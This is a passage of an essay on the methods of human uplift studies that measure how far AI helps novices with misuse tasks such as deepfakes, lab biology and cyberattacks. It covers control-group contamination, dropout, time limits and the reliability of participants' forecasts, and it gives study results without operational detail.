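Whether secret help counts as measurement error depends on what the study is measuring and on the rules of the session. Many misusers have a friend who is good with computers, so success with such a friend's help is realistic for them, but it spoils an estimate of what novices can do alone. In the open-ended session, participants could use any tool, so asking a chatbot to explain an error message would have been legitimate. The second session tested two named programs, and a chatbot that fixed the errors would have made those programs look easier to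 use than they were.

Participants can get much better help now than in 2023. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes how a participant can hand an entire study to an AI agent that operates a web browser by itself. The researchers had recently run a study without bot protection on Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants, and they report an "alarming rate" of answers that seemed to come from bots. They also found that automated classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports gave different estimates of how common AI use was.

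*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, and admitted only people in the United States with approval rates above 98 per cent. Its detection rules flagged 8 per cent of the 50 Prolific participants for using language models, and 83.7 per cent of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants, and none of those on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, a sign that they may not have been working independently.

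Neither figure applies directly to a two-hour deepfake session, because participants can hand a short survey to a chatbot much more easily than a task on a video call. The Prolific figure is also based on only four people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 per cent. But the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, so a remote study's results may depend heavily on which platform it recruits from.

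Researchers may also miss much of their participants' AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data online and found that 60 per cent of those with more than five years' experience had observed participants using language models. Those with one or two years' experience reported it less often, which suggests that some of them missed it. Only five of the researchers (11.4 per cent) used automated detection tools, and no such tool is always reliable.

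### How secret AI use hides uplift

Secret help makes people look more able in a study of absolute success, but in an uplift study it can make the AI system look less useful, because it can improve the results of a control group that is supposed to work without AI. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contamination" when people in the control group use a forbidden AI tool, and "spillover" when the effects of AI reach others indirectly, such as through shared strategies. Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, and one practitioner interviewed for the paper expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug.

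The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let p₁ be the success rate with AI, p₀ the rate without it, and c the share of the control group who secretly use it. If those people succeed as often as the people who have AI openly, and are otherwise typical, the control group's success rate is

(1 − c)p₀ + cp₁

and the measured uplift is

p₁ − [(1 − c)p₀ + cp₁] = (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀).

Contamination therefore removes a share c of the true uplift. Suppose a tool raises success from 10 to 30 per cent, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If 8 per cent of the control group cheat, the measured uplift is 18.4 points, which is a tolerable error. If 83.7 per cent cheat, it is 3.3 points, and the researchers might conclude that a tool that triples success has almost no effect.

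*Principles and Guidelines* recommends comparing the groups as originally assigned, including people who cheated, and then, as a check, estimating the effect among those who followed the rules. In this simple case, the second estimate is the measured difference divided by 1 − c, so researchers need to know c. If they catch only half of the cheating, they correct for nearly half of the error when cheating is rare, but for much less when it is common. In the 83.7 per cent case, their corrected uplift would be about 5.6 points instead of 20.

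### Safeguards in a supervised laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had far more control over its participants. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks, supplied Chromebooks and smartphones, and kept the group with language models and the internet-only group in separate rooms. For the internet-only group, it blocked AI tools on the devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post, and the study blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an outsider for help. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used.

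The rules forbade participants from consulting a chatbot, but these measures could not stop them from doing so at home. The researchers therefore asked about it when participants finished or left the study. Of the 76 people in the internet-only group, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study and four admitted using one, two of them once and two in up to a quarter of sessions. The other seven did not answer. If all seven had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14.5 per cent. Some of the 65 may have lied, but excluding the four who admitted using AI changed none of the conclusions.

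The contrast with the deepfake study does not show how much difference remote working makes, because the tasks were different and the laboratory study ran for weeks rather than hours. A clean comparison would randomly assign people to do the same task at home or in a laboratory, with the same time limit and kind of computer.

The laboratory rules also made the setting less like real life, where a stuck novice can post a question on a forum. Paskov and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which short, tightly controlled studies make it easier to tell what caused a result, while longer, more realistic ones give participants more chances to break the rules or share what they have learned.

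The practitioners interviewed suggested several remedies. Researchers can monitor the control group's AI use and remove people who break the rules, or keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from scattered places. They can supply restricted laptops and block websites. After the study, they can also offer an amnesty that lets participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty, then exclude those participants' data.

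An amnesty is easy to offer and works as well remotely as in a laboratory, provided that participants believe they will not be penalized. Researchers could mail participants restricted laptops, which would also reduce differences in hardware, but participants at home would still have their own phones.

Excluding control participants who admit to using a chatbot can introduce a new error. They may be mostly people who were stuck. If so, removing them leaves an unusually capable control group and makes the uplift look too small. This is a good reason to keep everyone in the main comparison and use the exclusions only as a check. Paskov and colleagues point out that paying for success makes participants try harder but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Several practitioners wanted incentives that reward following the rules.

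### Who is missing from the count

The invitation to the deepfake study gave the topic but did not describe the tasks. Those who signed up were probably more curious about deepfakes than the average student, which would tend to raise the success rate.

Mehta and colleagues grouped participants by the courses they reported taking, which are an imperfect guide to skill. Someone who edits videos as a hobby could be placed in the group with basic computer skills. Anyone who qualified for both the basic and the digital media group was placed in the digital media group. These errors don't change the overall count of nine successes in 39, but they would make any comparison between the groups less accurate. They matter more in a study that admits only novices, because people who want the fee have a reason to play down their experience. A short practical test before the session would catch some of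 these errors.

The team expected dropouts and invited 52 people. Eleven never started the first session, two left during it and 39 finished. The 11 did not know what the task would be, so they can't have stayed away because it looked too hard, and their absence is weak evidence about ability. One of the two who left was afraid of downloading malicious software, a worry that a study laptop would have removed. Counting the two who left as failures lowers the first session's success rate from 9 in 39 (23.1 per cent) to 9 in 41 (22.0 per cent).

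The second session is more of a problem. Only 29 people completed it, and assuming that they all came from the 39 who finished the first, the missing ten knew exactly what the task involved. Some may have stayed away because they had found it frustrating, and others because they had exams. The success rate for all 39 depends on how the ten would have done:

| Assumption about the missing ten | Successes | Rate |
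|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All would have failed | 17 of 39 | 43.6% |
| Three would have succeeded, about half the rate of those who returned | 20 of 39 | 51.3% |
| All would have succeeded | 27 of 39 | 69.2% |

The last row is implausible because most people had failed the first time. If the absentees were weaker than the rest, the rate would be between 44 and 59 per cent. Dropout could therefore have inflated the published rate by as much as 15 percentage points, while the time limit would have lowered it.

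The biology study reported results both for everyone assigned to a group and for those who attended regularly. Of its 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and the main analysis counted the other 25 as not having completed the tasks. In the internet-only group, the success rate for growing cells was 55.3 per cent among everyone assigned and 62.5 per cent among regular attendees. Attendance was better than in the deepfake study, where only 74 per cent came back for a single further session. However, the biology researchers had admitted only people who were available for the full eight weeks, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for completing the study.

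Treating every dropout as a failure makes sense if people left because the task was too hard, but is too harsh if they left for unrelated reasons. Comparing the two deepfake sessions using only the 29 people who did both avoids this problem. Mehta and colleagues do not report how many of the 29 succeeded the first time, but it was at most nine (31.0 per cent). Their success rate therefore rose by at least 27.6 percentage points, regardless of how the ten people who did not return would have done.

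## What happens when participants get more time

Mehta and colleagues gave everyone two hours, and the larger biology trials since then have also given everyone on a given task the same time limit, so none of them can show directly what a longer limit would have done. The evidence comes instead from examinations in which researchers varied the time limit, and from long trials that recorded participants' progress.

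### Extra time in examinations

Kane's tests of speed and of knowledge correspond to what testing specialists call speed tests and power tests. A speed test has easy questions but too little time to finish them, so extra time raises scores a lot. A power test has hard questions and enough time to try them all, so extra time hardly raises scores. The deepfake task, like most real exams, is a mixture of the two.

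Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004), in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, measured the effect of extra time on the SAT, the American university admissions test. They removed questions from 30-minute sections without changing the time limit. Some students got 23 verbal questions as part of a 35-question section, and others got the same 23 questions alone, which raised the time per question from 51 seconds to 78. The extra time raised verbal scores by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. In mathematics, where they cut the section from 25 questions to 17, scores rose by less than 30 points.

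High-scoring students tended to benefit more from extra time than low-scoring ones, and students with scores of 400 or below did not benefit at all. This is probably because strong students had run out of time on questions they could answer, while weak students had no more ideas to try.

The SAT results probably understate how much extra time would help in a misuse study. In a deepfake study, a few extra minutes can turn a failure into a success, so the effect could be large even though the average gain on an exam is small. A novice who gets stuck on a deepfake can also read a tutorial or try another program, and may be making progress again an hour later, while exam candidates can't look anything up. The SAT results are still a good reason to doubt that everyone who fails would benefit from more time.

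### Interim answers over as many as 13 hours

Besides collecting final answers, Zhang required participants to submit their current best guess every 30 minutes and rate their confidence in it. These interim guesses give a rough picture of what the same people would have scored under a shorter limit.

The study had two groups of novices. The first was ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film. They worked through written and multiple-choice biology problems over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The second group was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python. They did long coding and design tasks, typically one per person, either with AI or without.

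The limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice problem to 13 hours for a virology design task. The 13 hours consisted of two hours for reading a scientific paper, one hour for the first part of the task, and up to two hours for each of the other five parts. Participants paused the timer for breaks, so the limits covered only working time. A task could end long before the limit, because participants stopped if they decided that they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint.

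With AI, scores rose over time on most sets of problems. Without it, they stayed largely flat. The final scores show how far apart the groups ended up:

| Task | Time limit | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on handling human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
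| Another coding task in the same set | 5 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Virology design task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to about 17 per cent with it. (Zhang's headline factor of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is why it is larger than 17 divided by 5.)

The control group's flat scores are the best evidence in the study that time alone does little for people who are stuck. Zhang also had scores from experts, who answered the same multiple-choice questions with the internet but no AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. The experts scored 22.2 per cent on the virology troubleshooting questions. Novices without AI scored 5.1 per cent, although they had up to 90 minutes, at least three times as long.

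The different time limits also make it harder to interpret the paper's finding that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of problems with expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent, but the novices had at least three times as long to answer. With 90 minutes each, the experts might have closed the gap. The novices' lead over the control group is unaffected, since both groups had the same limit.

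Participants had five hours for the coding task on which everyone scored zero, and nothing suggests that another hour would have helped. One participant without AI found web searches "completely ineffective" and watched an entire video course to understand a standard method for comparing genetic sequences. A participant with AI reported never feeling particularly stuck.

Scores with AI fell slightly over time on the virology design task, which had the longest limit. The task had six different parts in a fixed order, so scores may have fallen only because some of the later parts were harder. The AI group did better than the control group on the fourth part and worse on the second, third and fifth. Zhang suspects that AI made little difference overall because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The researchers also accidentally left out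 an instruction that the last part's scoring relied on, and had to score people on seven criteria instead of ten.

One participant in the control group reported being stuck on an unfamiliar file format for the first 15 to 30 minutes and writing nothing down. After about 45 minutes, the documentation began to make sense and they made decent progress. With a half-hour limit, this participant would have counted as a complete failure.

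Only about 15 people attempted each coding task, divided between the two conditions, so two or three unusual participants could change the shape of a curve drawn from the interim scores. Stopping to restate an answer every half hour may also have changed how people worked. An average score at a late checkpoint can mislead if it covers only those still working, because the fastest and the most discouraged participants will have left by then.

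### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* included 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or 78 times the two hours of a deepfake session. Participants attended 37 sessions on average. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they had to work out the methods themselves. The researchers told them only what to produce and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

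The study had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together model the core of a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The counts for individual tasks below are calculated from the differences and ratios the researchers published.

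| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) |
| Producing the virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

Even with 156 hours, more than nine in ten people failed to complete the core sequence, and AI made no detectable difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction to a more than twofold increase.

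In the cell-growing task, by contrast, half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. On average, people with AI succeeded about six days earlier. That average treats people who had not succeeded by the end as if they had succeeded on the last day, much like the average time in the password study, so the difference reflects both that more people succeeded with AI and that they did so sooner. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but it was the only significant one of six such comparisons, and a result like that is more likely to arise by chance across six comparisons than in one.

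Participants in the internet-only group were still succeeding at the end of the trial. It took until day 45 of about 53 for half of them to grow the cells. A shorter trial would have recorded noticeably fewer successes, and a longer one probably more. This is partly because cells take days to grow, however skilled the participant. Participants had to keep them alive through three rounds of growth and transfer, and a mistake in the last round could set them back a week.

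Assembling DNA looks more like a task on which people were stuck. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA and the right chemicals before they could start. Those with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, and AI did not get participants to the end of the task. The researchers found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which novices had little chance of noticing.

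To see how far people got, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people completed each step in the AI group than in the other group, except for the final step of assembling DNA. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The differences are small and the researchers did this analysis after the main result, so it is suggestive at best. If it is right, more people in the AI group were partway through when the trial ended, and extra weeks might have helped that group more.

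The researchers suggest that future trials may need longer periods or larger pilot studies, because they had expected far more people to succeed. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the trial recorded 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. In a companion study, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting also predicted rates well above these results, at 12 and 27 per cent.

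When planning the study, the researchers assumed a success rate of 53 per cent for growing cells without AI, close to the actual 55.3. For assembling DNA, they assumed 58.5 per cent without AI and 85.5 per cent with it, but the actual rates were 18.4 and 15.6. The error was largest on the task where people seem to have lacked knowledge rather than time. A few more weeks would have given them more attempts, but they might have chosen the wrong pieces of DNA again.

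Not every task was available for the full eight weeks. Participants could not start measuring RNA until session 23, which left 17 sessions, or 68 hours, and most still had other tasks to finish. The success rate of about 8 per cent for measuring RNA may therefore reflect the late start as well as the task's difficulty, so it is not directly comparable with the rate for growing cells.

### Cyberattack challenges that hardly anyone finished

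Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with leading AI models and half without. The main challenges were three "attack chains", each a series of linked steps that make up a full simulated attack.

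Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so even the 18-point difference could be due to chance.

The near-universal failure is hard to interpret because the published summary does not give the time limits. The success rate would be the same whether participants had an afternoon, in which case many may have run out of time partway through a chain, or several days, in which case most had probably reached a step they could not do.

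Some of the results suggest that AI changed which participants kept going. Among novices, it helped most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A novice who would otherwise have given up at the first question might, with AI, be on the third when time runs out. Completion rates don't show this difference, which would lead to more successes only if the novice could also do the remaining steps.

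Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can be misleading when there is a time limit. For example, one person might need one hour without AI and another five, and an AI tool might halve both times, to half an hour and two and a half hours. With a three-hour limit, only the faster person finishes without AI, in one hour, while both finish with AI, in an average of an hour and a half. The average time of those who finished is longer with AI, even though the tool made each person twice as fast.

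AI also used up some participants' time. The model refused some requests from half of those who had it, and 40 per cent of these people needed three or more follow-up messages. This delay matters most in a short session, and someone with a week can also try a different model or work without AI.

Better tools may now have removed the obstacle on the harder chains. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared the people in the trial with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. They conclude that AI as of April 2026 puts offensive cyber capabilities within reach of many more people than the models of 2025 did, including people without special expertise. If an agent can complete a step that nearly everyone failed, a novice who can operate the agent may not need the skill or the extra hours. Longer sessions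 in the original trial would have measured more accurately what people could do with 2025 models, but they would not have shown how quickly that result would become outdated.

### Comparing the allowances

Earlier trials of AI and biological threats also differed widely in the time they allowed. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave teams seven weeks to plan an attack on paper, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Plans produced with AI were not clearly better than those produced with the internet alone. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

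Anthropic (2025) reports a larger effect in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*. Small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25 per cent on average, and people using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections.

Zhang criticises earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants and for allowing less time. The criticism about sample size is fair, but the one about time does not apply to RAND's trial, which allowed 80 hours.

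| Study | People | Task | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgeman and colleagues | SAT candidates | Exam questions | About half as much time again per question | Gains under 10 points (verbal) and under 30 (mathematics) |
| Mehta and colleagues | 39, then 29 | Deepfake video | 2 hours per session | 23.1% succeeded with any tool, 58.6% with prescribed tools |
| Mouton and colleagues | Small teams | Written attack plan | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | No clear difference with AI |
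| Anthropic | Small groups | Written acquisition plan | Up to two days | Average score 25% without AI, 63% with it |
| Zhang | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Accuracy about 5% without AI, 17% with it |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 | Laboratory work | 156 hours over eight weeks | 6.6% completed the core tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |

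The two studies differ in too many ways besides time to show whether AI matters less when people have more of it. In Zhang's study, novices had at most 13 hours to solve problems on a screen, and they were far more accurate with AI. In the laboratory study, novices had 156 hours for work that required steady hands and living cells, and those with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Zhang averaged scores over many separate problems, whereas the laboratory study's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks in a row. The participants were also different people, using overlapping but not identical sets of models.

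Zhang's study has the same problem. AI made its largest difference on a task with a five-hour limit and no significant difference on the task with a 13-hour limit, but the researchers set longer limits for more complicated tasks. The tasks also differed in format and in the material participants received.

In a long trial, the effect of extra time can be confounded with the effect of newer models. The laboratory participants gained access to GPT-5 about six weeks after the start and to Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before the end. Someone in the AI group who first succeeded in the last fortnight may have benefited from the extra weeks, a newer model, or both. Claude Opus 4 also came out halfway through Zhang's data collection. Only 11 per cent of participants used it, and Zhang found no significant effect on the results.

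Calendar time matters as well as hours of work. Zhang's participants could stop the clock and come back later. The laboratory participants had only four hours a day, but their cells grew overnight, and DNA test results came back within 24 hours. A person working in the laboratory for 156 consecutive hours would have achieved much less. Someone making a deepfake would probably also achieve less in one long session than in the same hours spread over several evenings.

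### How a time limit changes measured uplift

In a study of absolute success, a time limit can only lower the success rate compared with the ceiling. Its effect on uplift can go either way. If F₁(t) is the share of people with AI who have succeeded by time t, and F₀(t) is the share without it, the uplift measured at that time is

U(t) = F₁(t) − F₀(t).

The uplift changes with the limit unless the two curves rise by the same amount. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a share c of a group would eventually succeed, and that these people take a hours on average, with many finishing early and a few taking much longer. A standard curve for this is

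F(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/a)),

which starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off at the ceiling c. Three invented cases give very different results:

- AI only makes people faster. Both groups have a ceiling of 60 per cent, but the average time falls from four hours to two.
- AI only makes more people capable. The average time is four hours in both groups, but the ceiling rises from 30 to 60 per cent.
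- AI takes time to learn. The AI group achieves nothing in the first hour, after which its ceiling is 60 per cent and its average time three hours. The control group starts at once, with a ceiling of 40 per cent and the same average time.

| Uplift in percentage points | After 2 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only makes people faster | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| AI only makes more people capable | 12 | 26 | 30 |
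| AI takes time to learn | −2 | 17 | 20 |

After two hours, a tool that only saves time looks slightly more dangerous than one that doubles the number of people who can do the task. After a day, the time-saving tool has no measurable effect, while the other has an uplift of 30 points. A tool that takes time to learn looks harmless in a two-hour study, or even helpful to defenders.

Reporting the ratio of the two groups' success rates instead of the difference solves part of the problem. When AI only makes more people capable, the AI group's success rate is twice the control group's at every point, so a two-hour study measures the ratio correctly but greatly understates the difference. The ratio does not help in the other two cases. For example, when AI only makes people faster, the ratio falls from 1.6 at two hours to 1.0 at 24 hours.

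Real results show some of each pattern. The results for measuring liquids resemble the case where AI mainly saves time. Half of the people with AI had passed by about day two and half of the others by about day three, but by the end the success rates were only 4 percentage points apart. A trial that lasted two or three days would probably have found a larger uplift than the eight-week trial did. The results for growing cells fit less neatly, because AI users were faster and their final success rate was also 13.6 percentage points higher.

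Zhang's results are closer to the case where AI makes more people capable. With more time, scores rose for participants with AI and stayed flat for those without it, so a shorter limit would have understated the uplift on most of the tasks. The evidence that AI slows people down at first is weaker. Refusals took up participants' time in RAND's cyber trial, and AI users in Zhang's study expressed more frustration and wrote longer, slightly less clear answers, but neither study found that AI made people slower overall.

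When to measure uplift, like when to measure absolute success, depends on the misuser. Uplift at two hours shows how much a time-saving tool helps the impulsive student. But a two-hour study that found no uplift would be poor evidence that a tool is safe from misuse by the patient fraudster.

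## How far to trust participants who say they needed more time

Mehta and colleagues based their warning about the two-hour limit on participants who said afterwards that they could have made the fake with more time. The success rate with more time would have been far above the published rates if most of those participants were right, but may have been only slightly above them if most were wrong.

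When participants say they needed more time, the statement is hard to judge as a whole because it contains four claims, and they know much more about some than about others.

| Claim | What the participant can observe | What they have to predict | What researchers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was not stuck | What changed in the last half hour | Whether a new obstacle lies ahead | File times, error logs, requests for help |
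| I know the remaining steps | The plan they have in mind | Whether the plan is complete and would work | The plan, against a method known to work |
| I would persist | How motivated they feel now | How they would feel after two more hours of errors | Idle time, and how they reacted to earlier setbacks |
| The result would meet the standard | The unfinished output | The quality of the finished one | Their ratings of their own clips, against the examiners' ratings |

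Participants who say they needed more time are implying that they weren't stuck and that they knew what steps remained. Whether they were stuck is mostly something they could observe. Someone whose program produced a usable voice ten minutes before the end knows that they were making progress. Their account of the remaining steps is less reliable because they can't list a step they have never heard of, even if the account feels to them like observation. A beginner who has a voice recording and a video may think that only a moment's editing remains, and then find that the lips don't match the words.

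Participants who say they would have kept working are making a forecast, just as the researchers are about to pay them and let them go. How easily they can judge whether more time would have led to success depends on the standard for success. Mehta and colleagues counted any complete video made with deepfake tools, so participants could easily tell what would pass, but they would have to guess if the video had to fool Kevin's friends.

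The statement is true only if all four claims are true. Suppose a participant has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each claim, given that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so a participant can be fairly reliable on each claim and still be more likely than not to be wrong overall.

### Reasons to listen

Often only the participant knows what went wrong. The webcams showed faces, not screens, so a researcher could not tell whether someone had spent the last hour on a slow download, a misspelt file name or an idea they never understood. More time might not have helped with the last of these.

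Participants also report some problems during the session, and these reports are more credible than those made at the end. Deepfake participants who asked for help, for example, described the problem while they were still trying to solve it, so they had a reason to be accurate and little reason to claim that they had nearly finished. A message written late in the session saying that a program was still running would support a participant's later claim that they only needed to wait.

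Researchers can check participants' other statements against the files they submit. In the deepfake study, participants handed in their work with a final survey that asked whether they had made a fake video, made fake audio, combined the two, and produced a realistic result. Mehta and colleagues do not report how well these answers matched what reviewers found in the files. The comparison would be useful because a participant who calls a distorted clip realistic probably also overestimates what they could have made with more time.

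### Reasons to discount

Participants who say they needed more time may be giving a socially acceptable answer. When they have failed at a task that the researchers evidently thought possible, it is more comfortable to write "I needed more time" than "I didn't understand it". The temptation may be strongest for people who signed up as having advanced computer skills.

The wording of the question could also have produced the answer. The published outline of the final survey includes a question about how optimistic participants were about creating deepfakes, but none about extra time. Their remarks about time are more informative if they were unprompted, because participants then chose that explanation over all the others available. If they were asked whether they would have succeeded with more time, agreeing was an easy excuse.

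The $10 bonus depended on a finished fake, and no payment depended on whether participants were right that more time would have let them finish. Without a stated number of hours, that forecast could hardly be proved wrong, because someone who still has no deepfake after a week can say they needed two weeks.

These are reasons to suspect that participants might exaggerate. Forecasting experiments show that they would probably be too optimistic even if they tried to be accurate.

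### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish various pieces of work, then recorded when they did. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have since found that people underestimate completion times for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

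| Task | People | Average confidence of finishing by the predicted time | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 37 | Not asked | 29.7% |
| Academic project of their choice | 97 | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Personal project, such as fixing a bicycle | 78 | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| School assignment, with the student thinking aloud | 78 | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer tutorial, with no special prompting | 41 | Not reported | 29.3% |

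When the researchers asked people how confident they were of finishing on time, the share who did was only about half to three-fifths of the confidence they stated. The thesis students expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half had finished even by the date they gave for the case in which everything went as badly as possible.

A wish to impress does not seem to explain this optimism. Buehler and colleagues told some students with academic and personal projects that the study's purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions, and told the others only that it was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic. Telling deepfake participants that researchers will check their forecasts may therefore do little to make the forecasts more realistic.

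The thinking-aloud experiment suggests a better explanation. About 71 per cent of what students said while making a prediction was about their plans for the work and how it would go. Only 3 per cent was about possible obstacles, and 7 per cent was about their past experience. A participant in a deepfake study who pictures the remaining steps going well will likewise leave errors out of their estimate of the time they need.

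The students gave more temporary and specific causes for their own past lateness than for a friend's. A time limit is this kind of cause. It applied to one task on one afternoon, so participants can blame it without concluding anything about their own ability. But the limit was real, and for some participants it was probably the correct explanation.

### Late is different from never

The same experiments support participants who say they would have finished. Most of the students did finish, though not when they had predicted. Of the 37 thesis students, 33 submitted within two semesters of the survey. Students eventually completed 91 of the 97 academic projects and 62 of the 78 personal ones.

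The planning fallacy is therefore a strong reason to doubt a participant who says "another half hour", but a much weaker reason to doubt one who says "I would have got there in the end". However, the students were doing work they had mostly chosen themselves or that their courses had prepared them for. A novice making a deepfake may lack something that persistence won't supply, and so could be much less likely than the students to finish eventually.

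The size of the delays doesn't transfer well to supervised sessions either. The computer tutorial took about an hour of work, yet students finished it six or seven days after receiving it, because they couldn't start until at least the next day and then had other things to do. A participant in a supervised session has nothing else to do, so interruptions should distort their estimate of working time less. The experiments are a better guide to a misuser at home, who may plan to finish a fake at the weekend and still be working on it two weeks later.

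Optimistic forecasts can also be informative. Among the thesis students, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 means that predictions track outcomes perfectly and 0 means that they are no guide. It was 0.81 for the school assignments, but only 0.36 for the academic projects and 0.48 for the personal ones. If one deepfake participant asks for 20 more minutes and another asks for ten hours, the first was probably closer to finishing, even if both needed longer than they said.

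Stated confidence was less useful than the predicted times. Students who were more certain were somewhat more likely to finish their academic projects on time (a correlation of 0.29), but the relationship was not significant in the thinking-aloud experiment.

### Removing the bias from a forecast

Buehler and colleagues found that students in the tutorial experiment made more realistic forecasts when they first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work, worked out when they would finish if they kept to that pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen. Recalling their past work alone made little difference.

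| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29.3% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38.1% |
| Connected past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60.0% |

Students who made the connection were no longer too optimistic on average and guessed too late about as often as too early, but their individual predictions were no more accurate.

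When participants' estimates of the extra time they needed err in both directions, they are poor predictions of when any one person would finish. They are more useful in a misuse study, which estimates the share of a group who would succeed, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a group total. If all the errors are optimistic, they add up, and a larger sample doesn't correct them.

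Asking the thesis students for a pessimistic forecast had a similar effect. Their worst-case dates were too early by 6.9 days on average, compared with 21.6 days for their best guesses, but the typical individual error was about 23 days for both.

A beginner who says they needed more time may be too hopeful, but the researcher's scepticism may also be inaccurate. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish a task, the observers relied more on that person's past record than the person did, and they overestimated the time. A researcher who has watched a beginner struggle for two hours may be too pessimistic in the same way.

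### Forecasts of work done with AI

Participants in a deepfake study today would probably ask a chatbot to explain errors or write code, and their forecasts would depend on how much time they thought it saved them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such beliefs in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, the same as the limit in the deepfake study.

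For each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take them with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent. After the trial, they believed it had reduced their time by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

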